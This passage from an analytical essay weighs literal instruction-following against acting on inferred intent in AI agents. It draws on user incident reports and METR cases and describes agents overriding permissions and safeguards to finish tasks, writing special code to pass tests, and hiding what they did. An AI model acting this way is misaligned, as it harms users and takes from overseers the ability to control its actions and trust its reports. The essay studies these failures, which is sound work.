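The shares add up to more than 100% because one report can have several labels. The table leaves out five other labels, each applied to at most 2.3% of the reports. Overeagerness appears about seven times as often as reward hacking. In 40.7% of the reports the incident did no real damage, and in 3.4% it caused severe harm.

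These are complaints that people chose to post, and nobody has verified them. The published figures come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong and leave out the posts the makers collected from X, so they mostly represent programmers and people interested in technology. The collection also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A user who finds a folder missing will probably complain, while one whose agent wrote special code to pass a test may never find out. If overreach and gaming were equally common, but users noticed and reported half of the overreach and only 5% of the gaming, they would report ten times as much overreach as gaming.

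The biggest obstacle to using these figures as evidence against agents that infer intentions is what the label "overeagerness" covers. The collection's write-up, also titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, defines overeagerness as overriding permissions or safeguards to finish a task, and classifies it as a kind of reward hacking. An agent that does this has usually put finishing the task above the user's wishes, and often above explicit instructions, rather than tried to infer what the user would want and guessed wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that such behaviour comes from a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success.

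METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* supports that reading. It describes 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intention, and 25 of those cases involved both overreach and deception. An agent that hides what it did probably didn't expect the user to approve. METR selected the cases partly because they were interesting and relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, so the cases don't show how common this behavior is either.

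The reports therefore support the defender's case less strongly than the 43.4% figure suggests, but they do show that users often dislike it when agents take more initiative than they were allowed. Training a model to go beyond its instructions could make this problem worse if the model learns to take initiative faster than it learns where people want it to stop.

### Comparing the two policies

The comparison depends on the agent's strength as well as its policy.

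| What the author wants to know | Weak, literal | Weak, acts on intention | Strong, literal | Strong, acts on intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it satisfy the text? | Unsure, because it may fail | Unsure, because it may fail or misread the request | Almost certainly | Usually, unless it expects the author to object |
| By what means? | Easy to guess | Harder to guess | Hard to guess | Hard to guess, unless it asks first |
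| With what side effects? | Few and familiar | Few, but some will be puzzling | Hard to guess | Probably acceptable, if it understands the author well |

For a weak agent, literal compliance is more predictable in all three ways. Few bad actions are available to the agent, so guessing at intentions adds errors and prevents little harm. With a strong agent, acting on inferred intention makes the author somewhat less certain that the agent will follow the text, but more confident about the side effects. Neither policy makes the agent's method easy to foresee.

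As a hypothetical example, suppose a weak agent does something unacceptable in 1% of its tasks when it follows instructions literally, and in 10% when it acts on inferred intention, because it often misreads people. For a strong agent, suppose the figures are 30% for literal compliance, because it finds so many shortcuts, and 3% for acting on intention, because it understands people better. Somewhere between these two levels of capability, acting on intention becomes the safer policy. With real agents, this crossover might come late or never. It happens only if the agent's understanding of people improves along with its other abilities, and if training makes the agent use that understanding even when a grader would reward something else.

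An agent can also use inferred intention only to rule out some of the actions that the text allows. Let S be the actions that satisfy the text, as before, and let Ĝ be the actions that the agent believes the author would accept. An agent that acts only on intention may do anything in Ĝ, including things that nobody asked for. The more restricted agent may take only actions that are in both S and Ĝ, and if there are none, it asks for clarification.

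This policy keeps part of what defenders of literal agents value, because the text still limits what the agent may do. If the instruction is "answer the open tickets without giving refunds", the manager can rule out a surprise refund by reading the instruction, and can be fairly confident that the agent won't answer everyone with an automatic message. The policy can still fail if the agent wrongly rejects the honest work and accepts a shortcut, and it also rules out welcome surprises that the text doesn't cover. OpenAI's scope of autonomy works similarly. The agent booking the London trip can use what it knows about the traveller to turn down a cheap flight with two changes, but it can't decide that the traveller would be happier in Paris.
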